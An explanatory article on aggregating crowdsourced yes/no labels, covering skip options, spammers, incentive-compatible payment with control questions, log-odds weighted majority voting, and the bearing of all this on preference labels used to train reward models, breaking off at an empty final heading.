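# Weighted majority voting over crowd labels with skipped answers and spammers, and its use on human-feedback data

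## Crowd labels, skipped answers and the damage done by guessing

Crowdsourced labelling means paying many people small sums to label data, such as whether a photograph contains a dog, whether a comment is abusive, or which sound a recording contains. Machine-learning systems then learn from the labelled data. ImageNet, the photograph collection behind much of the progress in computer vision, contains about 14 million annotations from roughly 25,000 people, according to *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a review of the field by Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues. These annotators, called "workers" in older papers, differ in skill and care. The organiser usually knows nothing about them, and so will often ask several annotators the same question and combine their answers into one label.

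On a yes/no question, an annotator can give a definitive answer (yes or no) or, if the organiser offers a skip option (a "reject option" in the papers), leave the question blank. Some annotators guess when they should skip. Others are spammers, whose answers do not depend on the question, typically because they only want the fee. A spammer who guesses at random is right half the time, and so is one who always answers yes, provided yes and no are correct equally often.

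Li, Vempaty and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-object Classification via Crowdsourcing with a Reject Option*, gave the version with skipping a mathematical form. W annotators each receive the same N questions, and a given annotator answers n of them. An honest annotator has some probability of skipping a question and, having decided to answer, some probability of being right. Both vary from person to person. Since the crowd is anonymous, the organiser has to work with averages: m is the average probability that an honest annotator skips a question, and μ is the average accuracy of the answers honest annotators do give. Li and Varshney (2017), in *Optimal Crowdsourced Classification with a Reject Option in the Presence of Spammers*, put S spammers into the crowd, of whom S_all answer every question and S_skip answer none, so that S = S_all + S_skip. (Their own symbol for the number of spammers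 is M, which they also use for the number of classes.)

### From one class label to several yes/no questions

Many labels have more than two possible values. If there are M classes, the organiser can number them in binary and ask for one digit at a time. N yes/no questions can distinguish up to 2^N classes, so M classes need N = ⌈log₂ M⌉ questions, where the brackets mean rounding up. Four classes take two questions, five take three, and a thousand take ten.

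Li and colleagues illustrate this with speech transcription by people who do not know the language and write what they hear in their own spelling. Hindi has four consonants made by stopping the air at the back of the mouth. They differ in aspiration (whether a puff of breath follows) and voicing (whether the vocal cords vibrate), so one question about each feature is enough to identify the consonant.

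| Consonant | Aspirated? | Voiced? |
|---|---|---|
| क (k) | no | no |
| ख (kh) | yes | no |
| ग (g) | no | yes |
| घ (gh) | yes | yes |

Italian does not distinguish sounds by aspiration, and people who did not learn a distinction in childhood may be unable to hear it later. An Italian annotator can hear that *gh* is voiced but cannot tell it from *g*. If skipping is allowed, the annotator leaves the aspiration question blank, and the voicing answer still narrows four candidates to two. If the organiser requires an answer, the annotator has to guess, and half the time the organiser receives *g* with no sign that it was a guess.

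Splitting the label lets someone who could not have named the consonant contribute half of what is needed. But the label is right only if the crowd's combined answer to every question is right. And when M is not a power of two, some combinations of answers match no class. With five classes and three questions, for example, three of the eight combinations are unused. Li and colleagues count such a result as an error.

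The organiser can total the support for each whole class, or settle each question separately and combine the answers into a class. The two procedures can give different results, although Li and colleagues state as a proposition that they never do. Suppose seven annotators answer both questions and count equally; three report *k*, two report *kh* and two report *gh*. By class, *k* wins with three votes. By question, four of the seven heard aspiration and five heard no voicing, so the label is *kh*. Counting by question is better if an annotator's errors on one question are unrelated to errors on the other, because a count by class ignores the fact that the people who reported *gh* agreed with those who reported *kh* about aspiration. The difference matters because Li and colleagues calculate error rates question by question but derive their weights from the count by class.

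### Counting every answer equally

Simple majority voting counts every definitive answer equally and takes the more frequent one, breaking ties with a coin toss. Its behaviour is easy to work out by hand.

Take three annotators, each right 75% of the time, whose errors are independent. Over 64 typical questions, all three are right on 27, exactly two on 27, exactly one on 9, and none on the last one. The majority is right on 54 of the 64, or 84.4%. Five such annotators do better still. The chance that at least three of the five are right is

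10 × 0.75³ × 0.25² + 5 × 0.75⁴ × 0.25 + 0.75⁵ = 0.89648,

or 89.6%.

If the three honest annotators stay and the other two guess at random, the guessers can change the outcome only where the honest annotators split two to one and both guesses go against their majority. Both guesses do so in a quarter of these splits. The honest majority was right in 27 of the splits, and the guessers overturn 6.75 of those on average. It was wrong in the other 9, and the guessers correct 2.25. That leaves 49.5 right out of 64, or 77.3%. A single guesser would lower accuracy by the same amount, by creating ties that are then broken at random.

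| Who answers | One question right | Two-question label right |
|---|---|---|
| One honest annotator | 75.0% | 56.3% |
| Three honest | 84.4% | 71.2% |
| Five honest | 89.6% | 80.4% |
| Three honest, two guessers | 77.3% | 59.8% |
| Three honest, four guessers | 73.0% | 53.4% |

The last column assumes that errors on the two questions are independent. With two guessers, the organiser pays for five answers and gets a label barely better than one honest annotator's. With four guessers, the label is worse than one honest annotator's.

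The guesses favour neither side, but they still lower accuracy because most of the majorities they disturb are correct. In the example, 27 of the 36 narrow votes were right before the guessers were added. The guesses are equally likely to flip any of the 36, so on average they break three correct results for every wrong one they fix.

An annotator can do harm without being a pure guesser. If the two extra annotators are each right with probability q, the same calculation shows that they correct the group's answer on 9q² of the 64 questions and spoil it on 27(1 − q)². These are equal when q is about 63.4%. Two extra annotators who are right 60% of the time therefore lower the group's accuracy, to 82.7%, even though their answers contain information. The harm comes from counting every answer equally. An organiser who could recognise random guessers would give their answers no weight and return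 to 84.4%. The log-odds weight, log(p/(1 − p)) for an annotator who is right with probability p, does this because it is zero at p = 1/2.

Honest workers may also have to guess. Suppose three Hindi speakers and two Italians label the consonants above, and each is right 75% of the time about the distinctions they can hear. All five can hear voicing, and their majority is right about it 89.6% of the time. The Italians cannot hear aspiration, and the majority is right about it 77.3% of the time if they have to guess and 84.4% if they may skip. The complete label is right 69.3% of the time with forced guessing and 75.6% with skipping.

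### What the sums take for granted

These figures illustrate Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which concerns a group voting between two options, one of them correct. If members are right independently of one another, each with the same probability above one half, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows (in odd numbers), and its accuracy approaches certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out the modern versions and is sceptical of the conclusion about certainty, mainly because the theorem's conditions rarely all hold at once.

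One condition is that a right answer exists independently of the vote. The Hindi consonant task meets this condition because the speaker said one of the four consonants. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the "ground truth" may itself be partly subjective in medical diagnosis, sentiment analysis and judging art.

Accuracy also has to exceed one half. Below that, adding annotators makes the majority less accurate. If each annotator is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time and a majority of five 31.7%. Li and colleagues assume that an annotator who answers when they could have skipped is more likely right than wrong. This is plausible for honest people on ordinary questions, but less so when a question is misleading and the annotator doesn't realize it.

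Independence is probably the condition that fails most often. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that people who never communicate can still err together when something affects them all, such as poor evidence or noisy surroundings. For example, a badly recorded syllable will mislead most of the people who hear it. Suppose that 80% of the questions are clear, and each annotator is right on 90% of those, while the other 20% are misleading, and each annotator is right on only 15% of those. Average accuracy is still 75%. But a majority of three annotators is now right 79.0% of the time, instead of the 84.4% expected if their errors were independent, and a majority of five is right 79.8% of the time instead of 89.6%. Adding more annotators leaves accuracy at about 80%, because larger crowds are more likely to choose the wrong answer on the misleading questions.

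### Preference labels and reward models

Developers also use paid judgements of a similar kind to train AI chat systems. An annotator reads a request and two AI-written answers, then records which answer is better. This record is called a preference label. The method suits tasks for which nobody can write a formula for a good answer, such as choosing between two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Some organisers ask for a graded judgement, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Anthropic used an eight-step scale in its early work, but reduced each judgement to a plain choice before training. Human labels are expensive. Lambert puts the price in 2026 at a dollar or more each, sometimes above ten dollars per request.

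Preference labels affect the AI system through a reward model, which is usually a language model that developers have altered to output a single score for a request and an answer. They train it on the labels until it tends to score the preferred answer higher. The AI system then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the system towards higher-scoring answers. No annotator sees most of these new answers, so a consistent mistake in the labels can become a regular feature of the finished system.

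The link between scores and labels is normally the Bradley–Terry model. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b))).

Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. Equal scores give 50%, scores of 2 and 1 give 73.1%, and a gap of about 1.10, which is log 3, gives 75%. Training chooses the scores that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, points out that this amounts to logistic regression on score differences. The penalty for each label is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the recorded choice. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the penalty is 0.31 for a label in favour of A and 1.31 for a label in favour of B. The surprising label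 also produces a gradient on the gap about 2.7 times as large as the expected one does, whether it came from a careful annotator with unusual taste or from someone clicking at random. The same textbook treats the model as an approximation to a more complicated process of judgement, useful because it gives a simple penalty to minimise.

Most of the assumptions behind the majority calculations hold less well for preferences. A comparison may have no single right answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, notes that two reasonable annotators may disagree, and Lambert adds that the preferred answer is often just the less faulty of the two. Annotators may share a taste for long or confident answers, and then their errors are not independent. "Right more than half the time" has no clear meaning until someone decides what counts as right. Often only one annotator judges a given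 pair, so there is no majority to count.

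## Collecting the answers: the skip option, control questions and pay

Before collecting answers, an organiser has to decide whether annotators may skip questions and how skipping will affect their pay. The organiser should make these decisions together, because an annotator who is paid only for answering has a reason to guess even when skipping is allowed.

### What a skip option changes

The organiser can tell when an annotator has skipped a question, but not when they were forced to guess, and can ignore the skip or ask somebody else. But annotators also skip questions they would have got right. If they skip whenever they are less than 75% confident, the organiser loses some answers that had a 70% chance of being correct.

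Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, simulated this trade for five kinds of crowd. Annotators skipped any yes/no question on which their confidence was below 75%, and a simple majority decided each answer. Skipping reduced errors in all five crowds. The results for two of them are easy to work out by hand. In the first, an annotator's confidence on each question is equally likely to lie anywhere between 50% and 100%, and equals their chance of being right. In the second, annotators know the answers to half the questions and can only guess the rest. Annotators in both crowds are right 75% of the time when they have to answer every question.

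| Annotators asked | Everyone must answer | Skipping allowed, confidence varies | Skipping allowed, annotators know or have no idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 68.8% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 84.4% | 83.8% | 93.8% |
| 5 | 89.6% | 90.5% | 98.4% |
| 7 | 92.9% | 94.2% | 99.6% |

A coin toss settles ties and questions that everyone skips. In the second crowd, the skip option removes only noise and raises accuracy a lot. In the first, it also removes useful answers, so it lowers accuracy slightly with three annotators and clearly with one. This matters for preference labels, which often come from one annotator per item. The figures leave out the benefit to the organiser of knowing which questions nobody answered. With three annotators from the first crowd, everyone skips one question in eight, and the labels on the rest are right 88.7% of the time.

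Skips also cost money if the organiser pays for them. Ding and Zhou (2016), in *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option*, asked when the expense is worthwhile. The number of annotators a majority vote needs for a given reliability grows roughly as 1/(2a − 1)², where a is their average accuracy. If only a fraction η of annotators answer, with average accuracy b, the number becomes roughly 1/(η(2b − 1)²). If a skip costs as much as an answer, allowing skips saves money when η(2b − 1)² > (2a − 1)². For the first crowd above, the two sides are 0.28 and 0.25, so the saving is about 11%. For the second they are 0.50 and 0.25, so half as many annotators are enough. (Ding and Zhou's own bound uses the confidence threshold in place of b, which is more pessimistic.) They tested the idea only on synthetic annotators with an average accuracy of 52%, and the savings grew as the annotators' abilities varied more.

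The threshold also affects m, the average rate at which honest annotators skip, and μ, the average accuracy of their answers. In the first crowd, a 75% threshold gives m = 0.5 and μ = 0.875, and a 90% threshold gives m = 0.8 and μ = 0.95. An organiser who changes the pay should therefore estimate both again.

### Paying annotators to skip

When workers are paid for every answer, a guess earns as much as a careful answer and a skip earns nothing. Paying only for correct answers still leaves guessing better than skipping, because a guess on a yes/no question has a 50% chance of earning the reward.

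The organiser needs control questions to tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose G of them are mixed at random among the N questions. Annotators do not know which ones they are, so they have to treat every question as one that might affect their pay.

An obvious fix is to pay for skips too. Suppose a correct control answer earns 1 unit, a skip earns T and a wrong answer earns nothing. An annotator with confidence p then expects to earn p by answering and T by skipping, so they do best by answering when p is above T and skipping when it is below. The organiser can set T according to the answer quality they want. But under this additive rule, someone who does no work and skips everything still collects a fraction T of the maximum bonus.

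Shah and Zhou calculate the bonus by multiplying instead of adding. It starts at T^G times its maximum. Each correct control answer multiplies it by 1/T, each skipped control question leaves it unchanged, and a single wrong answer reduces it to zero. With T = 1/2, G = 3 control questions and a maximum of 80 cents, workers can be told briefly that the bonus starts at 10 cents, doubles with every correct control answer, and drops to zero if they get any control question wrong.

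To see why this encourages honest skipping, suppose an annotator's expected bonus from the other questions is B. Skipping the current question leaves it at B. Answering with confidence p changes it to p × B/T, because the bonus grows to B/T with probability p and vanishes otherwise. Answering is therefore better when p is greater than T, whatever B is. Annotators who answer should choose the option they think most likely, since a higher p raises the expected bonus. This holds if the annotator wants the highest average pay, knows their own confidence, and regards the questions as independent.

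Other payment rules, such as the additive one, also encourage people to answer only when their confidence is above T. Shah and Zhou add a "no free lunch" condition, which requires the minimum possible payment if an annotator answers at least one control question and gets every answered one wrong. They prove that their rule is the only one that meets this condition and gives the right incentive.

The proof turns on an annotator whose confidence is exactly T, for whom answering and skipping must be equally good. Whatever happened on the other control questions,

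T × (pay if right) + (1 − T) × (pay if wrong) = pay if skipped.

If the minimum payment is zero, the no-free-lunch condition gives zero pay to someone who got one control question wrong and skipped the rest. If they answer one of the skipped questions instead, the right side of the equation is zero and no payment can be negative, so both terms on the left must be zero. Repeating this step shows that one mistake always cancels the bonus, however many other answers are right. For someone with no mistakes, the "pay if wrong" term therefore disappears, and a right answer must pay exactly 1/T times as much as a skip. The maximum bonus determines the starting amount.

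The next table compares average bonuses when there are three control questions, T = 0.75 and the maximum bonus is $1. "Pay per correct answer" gives a third of a dollar for each control question answered correctly and nothing for a skip.

| What the annotator does | Pay per correct answer | Additive rule | Shah and Zhou's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips everything | $0 | $0.75 | $0.42 |
| Guesses everything | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.125 |
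| Answers everything, right 60% of the time | $0.60 | $0.60 | $0.22 |
| Answers everything, right 90% of the time | $0.90 | $0.90 | $0.73 |

Under Shah and Zhou's rule, a guesser earns much less than someone who skips every question, and an annotator who is right 60% of the time also does better by skipping. Skipping every question still pays 42 cents, so a spammer who understands the rule will do that, which costs the organiser money but doesn't damage the labels.

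The organiser cannot remove this payment without undermining the incentive. If skipping everything paid nothing extra, an annotator unsure about every question would have nothing to lose by guessing. Shah and Zhou prove that no rule can avoid the problem, except in cases of no practical use, such as when the organiser already knows every answer. They also prove that, among all rules with the right incentive, theirs pays the least to people who skip everything, guess everything or mix the two.

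With more control questions, annotators earn less by skipping everything. With ten instead of three, they earn 5.6 cents. But the annotator who is right 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of receiving any bonus, down from 73%. The extra questions make this annotator's pay more variable, although Shah and Zhou suggest that they make pay less variable.

### Choosing control questions

A rule this strict needs a reliable answer key. If 5% of the "known" answers are wrong and there are three control questions, an annotator who makes no mistakes still loses the whole bonus 14% of the time. The control questions must also be impossible to recognise, or annotators can answer those carefully and guess the rest.

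Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, reached similar requirements for preference labels. In their scheme, the organiser estimates an annotator's quality from the control questions and pays a bonus if the estimate passes a statistical test. According to their theory, control questions should have nearly certain answers and the same format as ordinary questions. In their experiments, such questions revealed annotators' behaviour better than traditional survey checks, which instruct people to give a particular response. Close comparisons in preference data don't have nearly certain answers, so they can't be used as control questions, and passing the test is weak evidence that an annotator judges them well.

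Ding and Zhou describe a payment rule that needs no answer key. A skip earns T, an answer that agrees with the crowd's combined label earns 1, and any other answer earns nothing. They argue that this gives the same incentive as before, but this is true only if the combined label is always right. Suppose it is right 90% of the time, independently of the annotator. Someone who is 80% sure then agrees with it with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If T is 0.75, they should skip, although their confidence is above T. They should answer only if they are more than about 81% sure. The rule works worse on misleading questions, because annotators who make the common mistake earn 1 and those who answer correctly earn nothing.

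### Shah and Zhou's experiments

Shah and Zhou tried their rule on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, between June and October 2013. They designed nine tasks. In five, annotators answered multiple-choice questions to identify the Golden Gate Bridge, dog breeds, national leaders, the regions flags belong to, and textures. In the other four, they typed out number plates, blurred text or speech. Each task had three versions, and 35 people completed each version, for a total of 945 completed tasks. One version had no skip option and paid a fixed amount per correct control answer. Another had an "I'm not sure" option and the multiplying bonus. The third also asked annotators for their level of confidence.

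In the bridge task, annotators looked at 21 photographs, three of them controls, and received a fixed 3 cents plus a bonus. In the ordinary version, each correct control answer added 5 cents, so a guesser could expect a bonus of 7.5 cents. In the skip version, the bonus started at 5.9 cents and grew by half with each correct control answer, up to 19.9 cents. A guesser could expect a bonus of 2.5 cents, less than half the 5.9 cents for skipping everything.

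The error rate on answered questions was much lower in the skip version than in the ordinary one. Because skipping also left fewer answers to combine, Shah and Zhou tested whether the final labels improved. They repeatedly drew groups of 3, 5, 7, 9 or 11 annotators from the multiple-choice tasks and took majority votes. In most cases the skip version produced fewer wrong labels, often at most half as many. Total pay was similar or lower, and none of the annotators who commented complained.

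The results support using the skip option and the bonus rule together, but no version of the experiment combined a skip option with ordinary pay, so it cannot separate the effects of the two. Shah and Zhou call the experiments preliminary. They doubt that people fully understand a rule they see for a few minutes with a few cents at stake, and they do not expect moderate changes in the amounts to make much difference. Only the bridge task, which was a yes/no task, had T above one half. In the other eight tasks, T was one half or one third.

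Later evidence suggests that a skip button may have little effect on its own. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, describe a 2022 experiment by Beck and colleagues, who gave half of their annotators a "don't know" option. Fewer than 3% chose it, and the overall distribution of labels did not change. This eases survey researchers' old worry that people use "don't know" to avoid thinking. It also means that an organiser can't count on unsure annotators to identify themselves. Perhaps few annotators in the experiment were unsure, or perhaps they had no reason to admit it.

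### Annotators who dislike losing

Shah and Zhou assume that annotators try to maximise their average pay. They argue that this is reasonable because people complete tens or hundreds of small tasks a day, so luck evens out. But a rule that can wipe out a bonus may feel different from one that only fails to add to it. *Prospect Theory Based Crowdsourcing for Classification in the Presence of Spammers* (Geng, Li and Varshney, 2019) analyses the same payment rule using prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge risky choices.

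Their model has three parameters. Loss aversion, β, is how much more a loss hurts than an equal gain pleases. The parameter δ describes how quickly people become less sensitive to further gains or losses, and α describes how people distort probabilities, overrating small ones and underrating large ones. Setting all three to 1 gives the annotator Shah and Zhou assumed. Geng and colleagues take typical values of β = 2.25, δ = 0.88 and α = 0.69 from earlier experiments by Tversky and a colleague.

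An annotator with expected bonus Z and confidence t stands to gain Z(1 − T)/T by answering correctly and to lose Z by answering wrongly. Weighing the two with the model's formulas, they answer if

t/(1 − t) > β^(1/α) × (T/(1 − T))^(δ/α).

The paper's Theorem 1 has β^(δ/α) instead of β^(1/α), apparently through a slip in simplifying, but the difference is small. With the typical values and T = 0.75, the annotator answers only when at least 93% confident, or 92% by the printed formula. So a bonus designed to collect answers above 75% confidence would collect far fewer answers than intended, though better ones. To make the real threshold 75%, the organiser would have to set T at about 0.485. But at any T below one half, a spammer who maximises average pay should guess every question.

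The more serious error is in Corollary 1, which concerns spammers. A guesser has t = 1/2, so the left side of the inequality is 1. By Theorem 1, the guesser answers everything if T is below 1/(1 + β) and skips everything if T is above it. Geng and colleagues present the corollary as a consequence of the theorem, but it reverses the two cases, so that guessers answer everything when T is above 1/(1 + β). It also conflicts with their Proposition 1, which covers spammers without these biases. At β = 1 the cut-off is 1/2, and under Proposition 1 such spammers skip everything when T is above 1/2, which is correct.

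With β = 2.25, the cut-off is about 0.31, or 0.28 with the exponent corrected. Geng and colleagues expect organisers to set T above one half, since a worker's confidence in a yes/no answer need never be lower than that. Such a T is above both cut-offs, so a typical spammer should skip everything, and loss aversion strengthens the reason to skip. A spammer with the typical δ would prefer guessing at T = 0.6 only if β were below about 0.70, which means caring less about a loss than about an equal gain.

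This removes the paper's argument that Shah and Zhou's rule will attract spammers who answer everything. Geng and colleagues used the corollary to justify a crowd containing S_all spammers who answer everything and S_skip who skip everything. Their main simulations assume seven of each among 50 annotators. Spammers who answer everything may still turn up for reasons outside the model, such as not reading the rules, or wanting only the fixed payment and clicking through as fast as possible. One should expect them under ordinary pay per answer. The error does not affect the derivation of Geng and colleagues' weights, which takes S_all and S_skip as given. It affects only the reason for expecting a large S_all under Shah and Zhou's rule.

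The paper also makes a mistake about honest annotators. Its printed formula for the accuracy of a person's answers is the probability that their confidence exceeds the threshold, which is the share of questions they answer. By that formula, more cautious people would be less accurate. Accuracy should instead be their average confidence on the questions they answer.

### Asking how sure annotators are

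A skip option records two levels of confidence, and an organiser could ask for finer levels. In *Does Confidence Reporting from the Crowd Benefit Crowdsourcing Performance?* (2017), Li and Varshney advise against asking. They consider honest annotators who may skip, and who otherwise report their confidence on a scale of a few steps. They find that the best weights are the same with or without the reports. The reports could still help to estimate μ, but rounding confidence to the steps of the scale makes that estimate worse than one from control questions or from agreement with the majority. In one simulation, the estimate from reports could not rise above 0.875, because the method assigned that value to the highest step. The choice of estimate had almost no effect on the accuracy of the final labels.

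The claim about weights is weaker than it sounds. Li and Varshney's derivation replaces each annotator's accuracy with the crowd's average, so the individual reports drop out before the weights appear. They acknowledge that exact confidence would call for different weights, namely the log-odds weights. It would be strange if exact reports were valuable and slightly rounded ones worthless. Suppose one annotator says yes with 90% confidence, two say no with 60% confidence, and all three judge their own accuracy correctly. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, the probability of yes is

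(0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.8.

A count that ignores confidence chooses no, and is wrong four times in five.

In Shah and Zhou's third version, answers given with higher confidence were more often correct. A literature review in *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) cites work in which confidence reports improved the combined labels, and several studies that found annotators' confidence usually reliable. It also warns that unskilled people tend to overrate themselves. If they do, weighting by stated confidence gives extra influence to some of the least skilled people, so an organiser should first compare stated confidence with results on control questions.

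*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) used "unsure" as a partial vote. The study recruited 480 annotators to look at images of digits and mark yes, no or unsure for each digit from 0 to 9. It excluded anyone who failed one of three control questions, which left about six annotators per image. People used the unsure option more where the task was harder. On average, 14% of an image's annotators marked at least one digit unsure for ordinary handwritten digits, compared with 42% for images generated to be ambiguous.

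Pavlovic and colleagues then trained three small neural networks, either on the majority label or on the full distribution of answers, with "unsure" counting as half a yes. Training on the full distribution improved accuracy by one to four percentage points on the handwritten digits that annotators had disagreed on. Counting "unsure" as a whole yes worked even better for two of the three networks, so the benefit probably came from keeping the disagreement rather than from the half weight. Every annotator could answer "unsure", so the study doesn't test whether that option produced better labels than forcing a yes or no.

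## Weights when each annotator's accuracy is known or can be estimated

If the organiser knows how accurate each annotator is, a short derivation gives the best way to combine their answers.

### The log-odds weight

Suppose an annotator who answers a question is right with probability p, whatever the true answer is, and that different annotators' errors are independent. When the true answer is yes, this annotator says yes with probability p. When it is no, they say yes with probability 1 − p. A "yes" from them should therefore multiply the odds of yes by p/(1 − p), a factor that statisticians call the likelihood ratio. A "no" divides the odds by the same factor. Independence allows the organiser to multiply everyone's factors together, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

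log-odds of yes = log-odds before any answers + Σ log(p/(1 − p)) for those who said yes − Σ log(p/(1 − p)) for those who said no.

If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, the first term is zero, and the organiser should choose the side with the larger total. This rule is weighted majority voting with log-odds weights.

A skip also adds a term to the sum. If an annotator skips the same fraction s of questions whose true answer is yes and of those whose true answer is no, a skip multiplies the odds by s/s = 1 and adds log 1 = 0. But skipping can depend on the true answer. Suppose annotators looking for abusive comments skip 30% of the abusive ones, which are unpleasant to read closely, and 10% of the rest. Each skip then triples the odds of abuse and adds log 3 ≈ 1.10 to the total, as much as a "yes" from someone who is right 75% of the time.

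No other rule does better under these assumptions. Berend and Kontorovich (2018) give a short proof in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*. Suppose A says yes while B and C say no. Either A is right and the other two are wrong, or the reverse. Any rule succeeds in one case and fails in the other, and the log-odds weights pick the more probable case. Nitzan and Paroush published the rule in 1982 for groups of experts choosing between two options. Chair and Varshney derived a more general version in 1986 for sensors that report whether a target is present. Each sensor has separate rates of false alarms and missed targets, so its "yes" and "no" can have different weights.

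An annotator who is right 90% of the time has a weight of log 9 = 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. If the first says yes and three of the second kind say no, yes wins by 2.20 to 1.22 and is correct with probability 73%. It would take six annotators at 60% to outvote the one at 90%. A random guesser has a weight of zero. Someone who is right only 10% of the time has a weight of −2.20, so their "no" is strong evidence for yes. This could happen if they had confused the two buttons, but relying on the negative weight is risky because they may notice the mistake halfway through.

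*Distributed Weighting of Experts* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2022) gives the example of a group of five with accuracies of 60%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 90%. The best member's weight exceeds the other four weights combined, so that person decides every question and the group is right 90% of the time. With equal weights it is right 82% of the time. The weights don't have to be exact. If the organiser estimates accuracy by comparing the five with a judge who is right only 60% of the time, the estimated weights are much too small and too close together. The group is still right 89.8% of the time, because the other four overrule the best member only when they all agree.

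The log-odds before anyone answers matter when one answer is much more common than the other. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an odd number of annotators all have the same accuracy p, simple majority voting matches the best rule exactly when the share of items whose true answer is yes lies between 1 − p and p. For annotators who are right 75% of the time, that range is 25% to 75%. Suppose only 10% of comments are abusive and three such annotators judge each one. A simple majority is right 84.4% of the time, which is worse than the 90% from calling every comment harmless. The best rule calls a comment abusive only if all three annotators do, and is right 92.8% of the time.

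### How often the best rule is wrong

Berend and Kontorovich bound the error of the log-odds rule using one number, which they call the committee potential:

Φ = Σ (p − 1/2) log(p/(1 − p)).

They prove that the probability of a wrong label is at most e^(−Φ/2) and at least 3/(4(1 + e^(2Φ + 4√Φ))). This probability therefore goes to zero as the group grows if and only if Φ grows without limit.

An annotator with 90% accuracy adds 0.88 to Φ, one with 75% adds 0.27, and one with 60% adds 0.04, so the first contributes about 22 times as much as the last. No annotator lowers Φ, because the two factors in each term always have the same sign. With correct weights, adding an annotator with 60% accuracy cannot lower the accuracy of the vote, although it can in a simple majority.

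The bounds are better for comparing groups than for predicting error rates. Five annotators who are each 75% accurate have Φ = 1.37, which puts the error between 0.04% and 50%, while the actual error is 10.4%. An organiser who relied on the upper bound to guarantee an error of at most 1% would hire 34 such annotators, when 19 are enough.

Even so, Berend and Kontorovich's upper bound improves on the one from Hoeffding's inequality, the usual tool for sums of independent quantities. Hoeffding's bound is loose when the weights are very unequal. If one nearly perfect annotator dominates the group, it puts the error at no more than about 61%, however close to perfect that annotator is. Berend and Kontorovich avoid this by using a sharper inequality that takes each annotator's accuracy into account.

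### Estimating accuracy from control questions

In practice the organiser has to estimate p. The obvious estimate is the share of control questions that an annotator answered correctly, but it can fail badly when there are few of them. With three control questions, a random guesser gets all of them right one time in eight, which gives an estimate of 100% and an infinite weight, log(1/0). In a crowd with seven guessers, there is a 61% chance that at least one gets an infinite weight and outvotes every annotator whose weight is finite.

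Smoothing fixes the infinity. Before looking at the results, the organiser adds α imaginary right answers and β imaginary wrong ones. An annotator who answers k of G control questions correctly then gets the weight

log((α + k)/(β + G − k)).

Berend and Kontorovich prove that this is the best possible weight if the annotators' accuracies follow a Beta distribution with parameters α and β. Setting both to 1 assumes beforehand that every accuracy from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Another option is a linear weight, 2p̂ − 1, where p̂ is the estimated accuracy. It is roughly proportional to the log-odds weight when p̂ is near one half, and it never exceeds 1.

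| Control questions right | Unsmoothed log-odds | Smoothed, α = β = 1 | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| 3 of 3 | infinite | 1.39 | 1.00 |
| 9 of 10 | 2.20 | 1.61 | 0.80 |
| 10 of 10 | infinite | 2.40 | 1.00 |
| 27 of 30 | 2.20 | 1.95 | 0.80 |

The linear weight is the same for an annotator with three correct answers out of three as for one with ten out of ten, whereas the smoothed weight is higher for the second because there is more evidence of accuracy.

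Smoothing reduces but does not eliminate the damage from a lucky guesser. Suppose three annotators with 75% accuracy each have the correct weight of 1.10, and a guesser joins them after passing three control questions. With an infinite weight, the guesser decides every question, and accuracy falls from 84.4% to 50%. With a smoothed weight of 1.39, the guesser decides only the questions on which the others split, and accuracy is 70.3%. Adding control questions helps far more than smoothing, since a guesser has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten out of ten right.

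Berend and Kontorovich compared the three kinds of weight in two simulations with five annotators. In the first, they chose the accuracies to make the log-odds and linear rules differ as much as possible. The smoothed weights did best with very few control questions, and the unsmoothed ones did best with about 13 or more. In the second, they drew accuracies uniformly from 0 to 100%. The smoothed weights always did best, as the theory requires, and the unsmoothed ones overtook the linear ones only at about 60 control questions. That crowd is unrealistic because about half its members do worse than guessing, but with few control questions the three kinds of weight rank in the same order in both simulations. They also conjecture that, when the true accuracies are known, linear weights reduce accuracy by at most 1/16, or about six percentage points.

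Their guarantees for estimated weights need far more data. By one theorem, unsmoothed log-odds weights work nearly as well as the true ones once every annotator has answered enough control questions. For five annotators who are each 75% accurate, a typical choice of the theorem's settings requires about 6,700 control questions each and guarantees only an error below 87%. A second theorem uses only quantities the organiser can observe, and includes a test of whether to trust the vote. The same five annotators would have to answer 2,500 control questions each to keep the chance that a vote passes the test but gives the wrong label below 10%. These results show that the method is sound with enough control questions, but offer little guidance when each annotator has answered only ten.

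*Cheaper and Better* (2015) reports experiments on general-knowledge questions, ambiguous terms and photographs of birds, with ten control questions per annotator. Log-odds weights sometimes did worse than linear ones because several annotators had estimated accuracies close to 0 or 100%. Capping the weights did not fully solve the problem, though a tighter cap or more control questions helped. The paper recommends choosing a small group of the best annotators, often fewer than ten. In these experiments, such groups matched or beat much larger ones.

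### Estimating accuracy without control questions

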